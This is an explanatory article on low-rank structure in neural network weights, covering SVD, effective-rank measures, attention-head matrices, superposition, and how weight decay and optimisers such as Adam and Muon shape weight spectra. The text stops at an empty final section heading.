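# Low-rank structure in neural network weights and what it shows about learned representations

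## Rank, singular vectors and the parts of a transformer

A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, which are numbers in large matrices. A single entry rarely means anything by itself, so to find out what a network has learned, researchers often split a matrix into simpler matrices that add up to it and study those pieces. Many weight matrices have low rank, exactly or approximately, so researchers can study a few dozen pieces instead of half a million entries and still account for most of what the matrix does to the vectors passing through it.

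A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one. Some splits may isolate pieces that do separate jobs in the network. Others may only reflect the network's architecture, its training, or the researcher's choice of algebra. The central question in this area is which split, if any, shows what the network learned.

### Directions, rank and the singular value decomposition

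A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The simplest kind of matrix is u vᵀ, a column vector times a row vector. Applied to x, it gives u(vᵀx). The dot product vᵀx measures how far x points along v, and the output is u scaled by that number. In the usual shorthand, the matrix "reads" the direction v and "writes" the direction u. Every matrix is a sum of such rank-one components. Its rank is the smallest number of them needed, which is also the number of independent directions the output can take.

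Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, so a component that reads only one of them outputs zero for an input along the other. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a given set of directions, such as a line or plane through the origin. A rank-2 matrix acting on 768-dimensional vectors responds only to the part of its input that lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and it sends everything orthogonal to that subspace to zero.

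Take the small matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). One way to split it is by columns. The first component then reads (1, 0) and writes (3, 4), and the other reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 5). But the matrix is also the sum of

- the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), which reads the direction (1, 1) and writes the direction (1, 3), and
- the matrix with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which reads (1, −1) and writes (3, −1).

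Both splits are exact, and there are infinitely many others. If W = AB, where A has k columns and B has k rows, then each column of A times the matching row of B is one component. For any invertible k × k matrix R, W also equals (AR)(R⁻¹B), which gives k different components with the same sum.

The bulleted split is special because its two reading directions are orthogonal to each other and so are its two writing directions. This is the singular value decomposition, or SVD:

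W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here r is the rank. The right singular vectors vᵢ are input directions and the left singular vectors uᵢ are output directions. Each set consists of orthogonal vectors of length one. The singular values σᵢ are positive strengths in decreasing order, and together they form the spectrum. A singular direction is one term of the sum, with its two vectors and its strength. In the example, the strengths are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24.

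*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial post, builds the decomposition one vector at a time. The first vector, v₁, is the unit vector that W stretches most, and σ₁ is the length of Wv₁. Each later vector is the unit vector that W stretches most among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and the process continues until W maps every remaining vector to zero. The outputs are also orthogonal. If Wv₁ and Wv₂ were not at right angles, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would give a longer output, so v₁ would not be the unit vector that W stretches most.

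The singular values of a matrix are unique, but its singular vectors are not fully determined. The signs of uᵢ and vᵢ can be flipped together without changing the matrix, and when two singular values are equal, any pair of orthogonal directions in the plane spanned by their vectors works equally well. Which pair a researcher gets depends on the software, so neither vector has special significance on its own.

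The SVD is the default choice because of the Schmidt–Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, to use the full name given by Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*. The theorem says that keeping only the first k terms of the SVD gives a matrix at least as close to W as any other matrix of rank k or less, measured by squared error summed over all entries. The squared entries of W have the same sum as its squared singular values, so the error is the sum of the squared singular values that are dropped. In the example, the total is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 = 45 + 5. Keeping the first singular direction leaves an error of 5, while keeping either column alone leaves 25.

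The same truncation also minimises the largest error over inputs of length one. Let B be any matrix of rank k. The first k + 1 right singular vectors of W span a space of k + 1 dimensions, so that space must contain a direction that B sends to zero. W stretches vectors in that direction by a factor of at least σₖ₊₁, so B's error on a unit vector there is at least σₖ₊₁, which is the largest error of the truncated SVD. These results treat every input equally, regardless of which inputs a network actually receives.

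### How low is "low rank"?

Rank as defined above is sensitive to small changes. Adding a little random noise to a rank-one matrix raises its rank to the largest value its shape allows, even though the matrix still does almost the same thing to almost every vector. Thibeault and colleagues saw this in the connection matrices of 679 real networks, from the wiring of a fly's brain to social networks. The rank was often close to the number of nodes, while the stable rank, one of the softer measures described below, was generally under a tenth of that number.

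Several such measures are loosely called "effective rank". The table gives the most common ones for a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, and for the same matrix with sixty more singular values of 0.1.

| Measure | Formula | 4, 2, 1, 1 | With the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of σᵢ above zero | 4 | 64 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 3.36 | 22.9 |
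| Participation ratio, on squared singular values | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.375 | 1.41 |

The entropy version comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted a quantity that an optimiser could reduce smoothly, which is impossible with rank because it is always a whole number. They divide the singular values by their sum and treat the results, here 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, as a probability distribution. They then take the exponential of its entropy, which here is 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36. They prove that this effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only if all the non-zero singular values are equal.

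The participation ratio uses the squared singular values 16, 4, 1 and 1 and gives 22² / 274 ≈ 1.77. It also returns n for n equal values. If one of them shrinks slightly, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as "softer" than the rank. The stable rank divides the sum of squares by the largest square, which gives 22 / 16 = 1.375. Another common measure is the number of singular values needed to reach a given share of the sum of squares. For this matrix, two are enough to reach 90%.

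Whether the matrix is low-rank depends on whether small singular values should count. The tail in the last column contributes under 3% of the sum of squares, so the measures built on squares barely change, but the entropy effective rank rises almost sevenfold. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to the spread of language-model outputs and also attributes their disagreements to entropy's greater sensitivity to the tail.

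Papers also use "effective rank" to mean different things. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) defines it as the participation ratio, while *MLoRA* (2026) reserves the term for the entropy measure and notes that the two differ. Some papers compute the entropy from squared singular values, which changes the 3.36 above to 2.28. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy measure when both use the same distribution. This is not guaranteed when comparing values from different papers, and an effective rank of 12 means little unless the paper names the measure.

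### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still often use because it is small, this vector holds 768 numbers. The stream begins as an embedding of the token and its position. It then passes through 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, and each part adds the result of its computation back to the stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last token's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's prediction.

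In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) draw two consequences from the fact that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. First, the stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, so a late layer can directly read what an early layer wrote. Second, the stream's 768 coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore little point in asking what a single coordinate stands for. If the stream has meaningful parts, they are directions and subspaces, and the weight matrices are one place to look for them.

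An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. Every head has matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which each map 768 numbers to 64 (the head dimension), and W_O, which maps 64 numbers back to 768. In the description of a head below, r is the vector of the token doing the attending (the query token), and s₁, s₂, … are the vectors of that token and the ones before it (the key tokens).

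1. The head computes a query W_Q r and keys W_K sⱼ, and takes their dot products. The attention score is ℓⱼ = (W_Q r)ᵀ(W_K sⱼ) = rᵀΩsⱼ, where Ω = W_QᵀW_K is the query–key matrix.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: aⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ). Because of the exponential, a modest lead in score becomes a large share of the attention.
3. The head adds Σⱼ aⱼ W_OV sⱼ to the query token's stream, where W_OV = W_O W_V is the output–value matrix.

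Ω determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies from there. Both are 768 × 768 matrices with 589,824 entries, but neither can have a rank above 64 because the head passes everything through 64 numbers. An SVD of either one therefore has at most 64 terms. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) use this property in *Talking Heads* to search for the subspaces through which heads communicate. Real models are slightly more complicated. GPT-2 divides the scores by √64 before the softmax, some maps have added constants, and a normalisation step rescales the stream before each part reads it. Elhage and colleagues show how to fold most of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, leaving a scale factor that varies from token to token.

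The MLP part works on each token separately. One matrix maps the stream to a larger set of numbers, typically four times as many. A nonlinear function acts on each of these "neurons", and another matrix maps the result back. Each neuron has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, much like a rank-one component, except for the nonlinear function in between. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* makes this comparison and adds that, unlike singular vectors, the neurons' directions cannot all be orthogonal, because there are more neurons than dimensions.

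Papers use different transpose conventions, which can swap "left" and "right" singular vectors without changing the results. The notation here treats vectors as columns and multiplies them from the left, so the right singular vectors of W_OV are what the head reads and the left ones are what it writes. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use Ω for the matrix that most other authors call W_QK. In Ω = UΣVᵀ, the left singular vectors pair with the query token and the right ones with the key token. Some authors store W_Q and W_K the other way round and write the same product as W_Q W_Kᵀ. Merullo and colleagues use software that multiplies vectors from the right, so in their paper the direction a head writes is a right singular vector.

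### Features and superposition

A piece of a matrix can mean something only if it matches something, and the usual candidate is a feature. A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of the vectors a model computes as it runs) that stands for some property of the input, such as "this token is a name" or "this word is plural", and that the model uses. The last condition matters because, as Franco and colleagues point out, a researcher can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a model's activations, but this alone does not establish that the model uses it.

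According to the linear representation hypothesis, features are directions, and a token's vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A good deal of evidence supports this, though some features seem to need a subspace of several dimensions. Nobody has a reliable way to find the right directions in an arbitrary model.

One obstacle is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Demand for space in the residual stream is high. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A toy model that Franco and colleagues adopt from earlier work shows how a network can fit in extra features. The model must store 20 features in 10 dimensions and then recover the strength of each. After training, the features form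 10 pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions.

Suppose one feature in a pair is present with strength 0.7 and the other is absent. The readings are 0.7 and −0.7, and the model's output function sets negative numbers to zero, so both outputs are correct. If the features occur together with strengths 0.7 and 0.4, they partly cancel, and the model recovers 0.3 and 0. Researchers call this error "interference". It does little harm as long as the two features rarely occur together. But singular vectors are orthogonal, and 20 features in 10 dimensions cannot all be, so the singular vectors may fail to match the features.

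Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two tools for extracting features from superposition, will serve as points of comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and Franco and colleagues suggest that some of these autoencoders' known faults may arise because they use only activations and ignore the weights.

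### The indirect-object task

Testing whether a piece of a matrix does anything requires a behaviour that researchers already partly understand. The standard one comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the model's mistakes and reports 79.7% accuracy, presumably because it requires more than scoring the right name above the wrong one.

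A simple recipe solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, output the other. Wang and colleagues traced how attention heads carry this out, and three of the types they identified recur throughout later work. (A label such as 7.9 means head 9 in layer 7, counting from zero.)

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
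- Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the end of the sentence. They attend to the second "John" and write information that steers the next group of heads away from that name.
- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the end. They attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues used the weights to check that the name movers copy names in general. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by the head's W_OV and then by the unembedding matrix, and looked at which tokens scored highest. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that the inhibition heads send two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and that position has the larger effect.

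The rest of the evidence comes from interventions, including ablation, which means removing part of a model to see what changes. The crudest way is to set a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output. They preferred to replace the output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who did what but keeps the grammar. When they ablated every head outside their proposed 26-head circuit this way, the right name's average lead over the wrong one was still 87% of what it was in the full model.

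That is a good score, but the circuit is incomplete. A search looked for sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model would make the two differ most. With some of these sets removed, the gap was almost as large as the original lead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do little of this work, took it over. Removing a head or a singular direction can have little effect even when it matters a great deal in the intact model.

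## Where low rank comes from

A matrix in a trained network can have low rank because the architecture limits its rank or because training shrank most of its singular values towards zero. The architectural limit is known before training starts. When training lowers the rank, the result depends on the data and also on settings that have little to do with what the network is supposed to learn.

### Limits set by the architecture

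Each attention head in GPT-2 small has dimension 64, so Ω and W_OV have rank at most 64. An untrained head with random weights already reaches that limit, so a researcher can't learn anything about language from finding 64 non-zero singular values.

The shape of the spectrum below that limit is more informative. If W_Q and W_K have independent Gaussian entries, the largest singular value of each is about 1.8 times the smallest, so the non-zero singular values of Ω differ by a factor of at most about 3.3. A trained head whose first singular value is fifty times its thirtieth has changed a great deal during training. The spectrum alone does not show whether the data or the training method caused the change.

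The limit also applies only to single heads. Twelve heads of rank 64 can together write to all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Training determines which 64 dimensions each head uses, and that may reveal something about what the head does, but the number 64 is a design decision. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the usual choice of head size restricts what an attention layer can express.

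### Low-rank recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its own activity back through the same matrix again and again. If that matrix has low rank, the rank explains a good deal about the computation, more clearly than in any other kind of network. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018) studied the idea in *Linking Connectivity, Dynamics, and Computations in Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*, where the connections between model neurons are a low-rank matrix plus a random one. The simplest case leaves out the random part and uses a single rank-one component m nᵀ. The activity x of N neurons then follows

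dx/dt = −x + m nᵀφ(x)

where φ applies a nonlinear function, such as tanh, to each entry. The first term makes activity decay, and the second is the recurrent drive.

Since nᵀφ(x) is a single number, the drive points along m whatever the neurons are doing. Write x as κm plus a remainder orthogonal to m. The drive adds nothing to the remainder, which shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. After a short time x = κm, and the whole network obeys one equation in one variable:

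dκ/dt = −κ + nᵀφ(κm)

Suppose every entry of m is 1, every entry of n is 2/N, and φ is tanh. The equation becomes dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ. Activity can rest at κ = 0 or at about ±1.92, but a small push away from zero grows until κ reaches one of the outer values, so the network can store one bit. If the entries of n are 0.5/N instead, zero is the only resting point and all activity dies away. The two networks behave differently even though both matrices have rank one, because the rank only limits how many variables the network can compute with, and how those variables change depends on the vectors and the nonlinearity.

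The limit is still strong. A single equation of this kind cannot oscillate, so a network needs a rank of at least two to sustain a rhythm without outside input. By the same argument, the activity of a network with R components stays within the R directions they write to, plus at most one more dimension for each direction of external input. The rank of one head does not limit a transformer in this way, because the residual stream carries information past the head and other heads also write to the stream.

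Neuroscientists also fit low-rank networks to recorded brain activity, but a good fit need not recover the true mechanism. A recording constrains n only through the vectors φ(x) that occurred in it. If we add to n a vector orthogonal to all of these, the network still reproduces the recorded activity, but it can respond differently to a new state.

Unrecorded neurons cause a second problem. Suppose neuron A holds a constant value and drives neuron B, so that dB/dt = −B + A and B settles at A's value. Someone who records only B can fit the steady activity perfectly with dB/dt = −B + B, a model in which B sustains itself. An experimenter could distinguish the two by pushing B away from its steady value, because B would return to A's value in the real circuit but stay where it was pushed in the fitted model.

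### Why weight decay removes singular values

Weight decay, a standard training setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ is the strength of the decay. This penalty shrinks the singular values of a single matrix without favouring low rank, but it does favour low rank when a matrix is the product of two others, as Ω and W_OV are.

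The reason is visible with two numbers a and b whose product is all that matters to the loss. Their penalty can be rewritten as

½(a² + b²) = |ab| + ½(|a| − |b|)²

Training can make a and b equal in size without changing ab, which removes the last term and leaves a penalty of |ab|. A squared penalty w² pulls w towards zero more weakly as w shrinks, because its slope shrinks too. The slope of |w| stays constant, so its pull can bring a weakly useful product to exactly zero.

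For matrices, let W = AᵀB, with singular values σᵢ and singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ. Write ‖A‖² for the sum of A's squared entries. Each singular value satisfies

σᵢ = uᵢᵀWvᵢ = (Auᵢ)ᵀ(Bvᵢ) ≤ ½(‖Auᵢ‖² + ‖Bvᵢ‖²)

Now add these inequalities over all i. The uᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors, so the terms ‖Auᵢ‖² add up to at most ‖A‖², and the same holds for B. Hence

σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The two sides are equal if the rows of A are √σᵢ uᵢᵀ and the rows of B are √σᵢ vᵢᵀ. These matrices multiply to give W, and the squared entries of each sum to σ₁ + … + σᵣ. Across all pairs A and B that multiply to give W, the minimum of half the total of their squared entries is therefore the sum of W's singular values, called the nuclear norm. Penalising this half-total has the same best solutions as penalising the nuclear norm of the product.

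Suppose the best unpenalised W has singular values 4, 2 and 0.5, the loss is half the squared distance from that matrix, and λ = 1. The best penalised W keeps the same singular vectors, but each singular value s becomes the u ≥ 0 that minimises ½(s − u)² + u, which is s − 1, or 0 if s is below 1. The singular values are then 3, 1 and 0, so the rank falls from three to two. If W were a single matrix with the ordinary squared penalty, the penalty would halve every singular value, to 2, 1 and 0.25, and the rank would still be three.

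Kobayashi and colleagues prove two results that make this relevant to real training. First, for any differentiable loss, A and B are a local minimum of the loss with the squared penalty if and only if they are balanced (AAᵀ = BBᵀ) and their product is a local minimum of the loss with the nuclear-norm penalty, among matrices of the rank the factors allow. Second, in the limit of very small training steps, the imbalance AAᵀ − BBᵀ shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), so if the weights stay bounded, the two penalised losses soon become almost identical. The pressure towards low rank therefore begins long before training has converged. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, applies weight decay slightly differently, so the equivalence needs further simplifying assumptions there.

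### Weight decay in real attention layers

To test whether the effect appears in practice, Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and varied the decay separately for the attention and MLP weights. They measured rank as the smallest fraction of a matrix's singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger decay on the attention weights drastically reduced this measure for both Ω and W_OV. They found the same pattern in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and in a two-layer attention-only model trained to recall pairs of tokens. A decay strength of 0.1, the value used to train GPT-3 and Llama 2, gave noticeably lower ranks than no decay.

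Changing the amount of weight decay on the attention weights barely affected performance. The table shows perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) for each amount of decay. Standard errors are at most 0.04.

| Attention decay | MLP decay 0.1 | MLP decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.72 | 11.63 |
| 0.025 | 11.68 | 11.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.67 | 11.52 |
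| 0.25 | 11.70 | 11.58 |

A little weight decay on attention helps slightly, but more begins to hurt. Decay on the MLP weights matters more. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay held at 0.1, lowers perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that rank reduction can damage language models and recommend tuning the two kinds of decay separately. The damage in this table is small, though, and it is more striking that the ranks can change so much with almost no effect on average prediction.

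They also looked for the effect in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The rows of W_Q and W_K in its heads have nearly matching lengths, as balance requires, and the penalty on the factors almost equals the nuclear norm of their product. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the training experiments. Wide random matrices of equal scale are already close to balanced at initialisation, and according to the same equation, the imbalance shrinks under weight decay and stays constant without it. A model trained without weight decay might therefore show much of the same pattern.

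### Batch size, learning rate and merging

Weight decay can also lower the rank of a single matrix when combined with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank at most one, and the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Weight decay shrinks the contribution of older updates at every step. After n steps, the matrix equals a scaled-down copy of its earlier value plus a weighted sum of n recent gradients, and that sum has rank at most Bn. Once the scaled-down copy is small enough, the matrix is close to one of rank at most Bn.

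Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turn this argument into a theorem. Late in training, a fully connected layer's matrix, scaled to length one, lies within a distance ε of some matrix whose rank is at most

B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

where μ is the learning rate and the penalty is λ times the sum of squares, without the factor ½. The theorem assumes that the size of the weights settles down, which they confirmed for several networks, and assumes nothing about the data. Small batches, high learning rates and strong decay should all lower the rank. In a residual network classifying the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, each did. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect.

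The bound is loose. Galanti and colleagues chose a batch size of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.008 to show that it can be informative for a network 10,000 units wide. With these values and ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100. Changing the batch size to 16 and the weight decay to 0.0005 raises it above 300,000, more than the width of any ordinary layer. The bound is even looser for language models, because every token in a batch contributes a rank-one term and a batch usually contains far more tokens than a matrix has dimensions. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that these settings matter at realistic scales.

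Galanti and colleagues also asked whether lower rank helps a network generalise to new examples. Among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and slightly higher test accuracy. But batch size affects training in many other ways, and the researchers describe the effect of rank on generalisation as marginal.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, drop the batches and study full gradient descent at a stationary point, where the penalised loss has zero gradient. Their theorem covers classifiers with a logistic loss in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power, a condition that residual connections and normalisation break. It says that stronger decay forces the stable rank down on average across layers. (They define stable rank without the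 squares, which makes it the square root of the measure defined earlier.)

In their simplest experiment, they trained small networks with two hidden layers of ten units on 1,000 random inputs, labelled by a rapidly oscillating function that is hard to fit. As they raised the weight decay, the stable rank fell, even where the network misclassified many examples, so a low rank in such a network is not evidence that it has found the structure of its task.

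Low rank can still have practical consequences. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained two networks on separate tasks whose inputs were nearly orthogonal, then added their weight matrices. If the two networks had been trained long enough with enough weight decay, the merged network did almost as well on each task as the network trained for it. Merging failed when the decay was too weak, or when the inputs overlapped and the labels conflicted.

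In a network with one trained hidden layer, every gradient adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of W, and weight decay erases the random starting weights. W therefore ends up responding only to directions spanned by its training inputs, so it outputs almost nothing for inputs from the other task. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori attribute successful merging to low rank, but this proof requires only that the two networks respond to separate subspaces, which could each have many dimensions. These subspaces reflect the data in that they show where the training inputs lay, but a direction that a matrix responds to for this reason need not represent a concept.

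### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are one well-understood setting in which a matrix gains rank by learning the structure of its data piece by piece. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices with no nonlinear function in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how it learns, and Kobayashi and colleagues build on that analysis to cover weight decay.

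Consider a two-layer network that learns the properties of four things. All four grow. The sparrow and the carp move, while the pine and the tulip have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the sparrow flies, the carp swims, the pine has needles and the tulip has petals. Give each thing its own input unit and each property its own output unit. The correct mapping is then a 7 × 4 matrix of zeros and ones, and its SVD has an unusually clear meaning:

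- The first singular direction, with strength √7 ≈ 2.65, holds what all four things have in common.
- The second, with strength √3 ≈ 1.73, separates animals from plants.
- The last two both have strength 1. One separates the sparrow from the carp, and the other the pine from the tulip.

Suppose the weights start small, balanced and aligned with these directions. Each direction then learns independently of the others. If s is its strength in the data and u its current strength in the network, the squared-error loss gives

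du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor u appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so learning starts slowly. u follows an S-shaped curve with an early growth rate of 2s. It reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s), where u₀ is its starting value. With u₀ = 0.001, this happens at time 1.5 for the common properties, 2.2 for the split between animals and plants, and 3.5 for the finer distinctions. If training stops at time 2.5, the matrix is close to rank two, because the network has learned the split between animals and plants but almost nothing about finer distinctions, such as that between a sparrow and a carp.

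Weight decay has a similar effect even after unlimited training, since it reduces each direction's final strength from s to s − λ, or to zero if s is below λ. With λ = 1.2, the common properties and the animal–plant split remain, but both finer distinctions are removed. The singular directions in this example match concepts, but the rank also depends on λ and on when training stops. Since the two weakest directions have equal strengths, an SVD routine may return mixtures of the sparrow–carp and pine–tulip distinctions rather than each one separately.

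The exact solution requires uncorrelated, equally strong inputs and the special starting weights. Real language models meet none of these conditions and contain nonlinear functions throughout. The linear case shows that a low-rank matrix can reflect structure in the data, but researchers need separate evidence that it does so in a given transformer.

### Adam and Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. For years most language-model developers used Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the update to each entry of a weight matrix separately. Muon, a newer optimiser used for models as large as Kimi K2 (about a trillion parameters), works on the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum of gradients, takes the SVD UΣVᵀ of that sum (in practice, an approximation) and updates the weights along UVᵀ. Singular values of 4, 2 and 0.5, for example, all become 1. If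 the optimiser shapes the spectrum of the weights, training the same model with Adam and with Muon should produce different spectra.

A toy problem shows that the optimiser can affect singular vectors too. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) analyse a single matrix that must map one input x to one output y. They compare a simplified Muon with a simplified stand-in for Adam that follows only the signs of the gradient. Starting from zero, Muon converges to y xᵀ divided by the sum of the squares of x, and the stand-in converges to y sign(x)ᵀ divided by the sum of the absolute values of x. For x = (3, 4) and y = 1, these are (0.12, 0.16) and (0.143, 0.143). Both matrices have rank one and fit the data equally well, since they map x to 1, but the right singular vector points along (3, 4) for Muon and along (1, 1) for the stand-in.

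In real models, Muon generally produces flatter spectra. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a 160-million-parameter language model with each optimiser, using ten random seeds. The value, output and MLP matrices had flatter spectra under Muon on all four measures, including an entropy effective rank computed from squared singular values. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports higher stable and effective ranks under Muon in most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, Muon's solution has higher effective rank than Adam's at the same loss, so the difference in that model is not just a result of Muon training faster.

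Weight matrices trained with Muon still end up with low stable rank. In *NuMuon*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 16.8 billion tokens with both optimisers. Under AdamW, the stable rank of the MLP matrices dropped sharply at the start of training. Under Muon, it stayed high for a few hundred steps before declining, and ended somewhat higher than under AdamW. It was far below the maximum in both cases, and also in Kimi K2. Every Muon update has nearly equal singular values, so the low stable rank must come from how the updates accumulate. Many of them reinforce the same few directions and partly cancel in others. Structure in the data could cause this, but so could weight decay or the architecture.

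The size of the difference also depends on the task. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, report that AdamW's stable rank collapsed in a small language model trained on Shakespeare but not in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, where AdamW also outperformed Muon. These results call for some caution because the experiments are small and an AI system wrote all but one section of the paper. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) attributes most of Muon's flattening effect on the weights to limiting the update's largest singular values.

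### When rank changes and behaviour does not

A flatter spectrum may sometimes change which facts a model learns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some matrices store facts as rank-one components, and that common facts dominate the gradient's largest singular values. Because Muon equalises the singular values, it would strengthen rare facts as much as common ones. To test this, they trained models on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Both optimisers did well on the people who appeared often, but Muon did much better on the rest.

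But their results also show that a flatter spectrum doesn't always come with a much lower loss. Muon flattened the spectra of the query and key matrices about as much as those of the value and output matrices. Using it for the query and key matrices alone reduced the loss only from 3.92 to 3.89, while using it for the value and output matrices alone reduced the loss to 3.76.

A matrix's low rank is weak evidence about how many concepts it handles if the rank changes with weight decay or the optimiser while the model's behaviour stays about the same. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay drastically lowered the rank of attention matrices but changed perplexity by less than 1%. Dolatabadi and colleagues modified Muon so that each update uses only the strongest singular directions, and obtained models with lower stable rank that trained about as well. Qu and colleagues trained two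 561-million-parameter models, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned them to reach similar scores on a standard set of benchmarks. The query, key and value matrices of the Muon model had a notably higher stable rank. That difference came from the optimiser, and the benchmarks showed no corresponding difference in ability, so it would be odd to conclude that the Muon model had more concepts.

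It is hard to establish from average scores that behaviour stays the same, because they can hide differences in rare facts or in how a model responds to further training. Qu and colleagues found a difference of the second kind when they continued training their two models on Wikipedia text. Each model improved more with the optimiser it had originally been trained with. The Adam-trained model's perplexity fell to 71.0% of its original value with Adam and 71.9% with Muon, while the Muon-trained model's fell to 71.6% with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. They attribute this to the different structures the two optimisers leave in the weights, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the spectrum from the other differences between the models.

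## Why a large singular value need not mark an important direction

A singular value measures how much a weight matrix stretches an input of length one along the corresponding singular direction. It does not depend on how often inputs in that direction occur or on whether later layers use the result. The order in which an SVD lists the directions, from largest singular value to smallest, therefore need not match their importance to the network.

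Suppose W = diag(10, 1) and its two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The output coordinates then have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, so the outputs vary ten times as much along the direction with the smaller singular value. Keeping only the direction with singular value 10 gives a mean squared error of 1, while keeping only the other direction gives 0.01.

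### Weighting the SVD by the data

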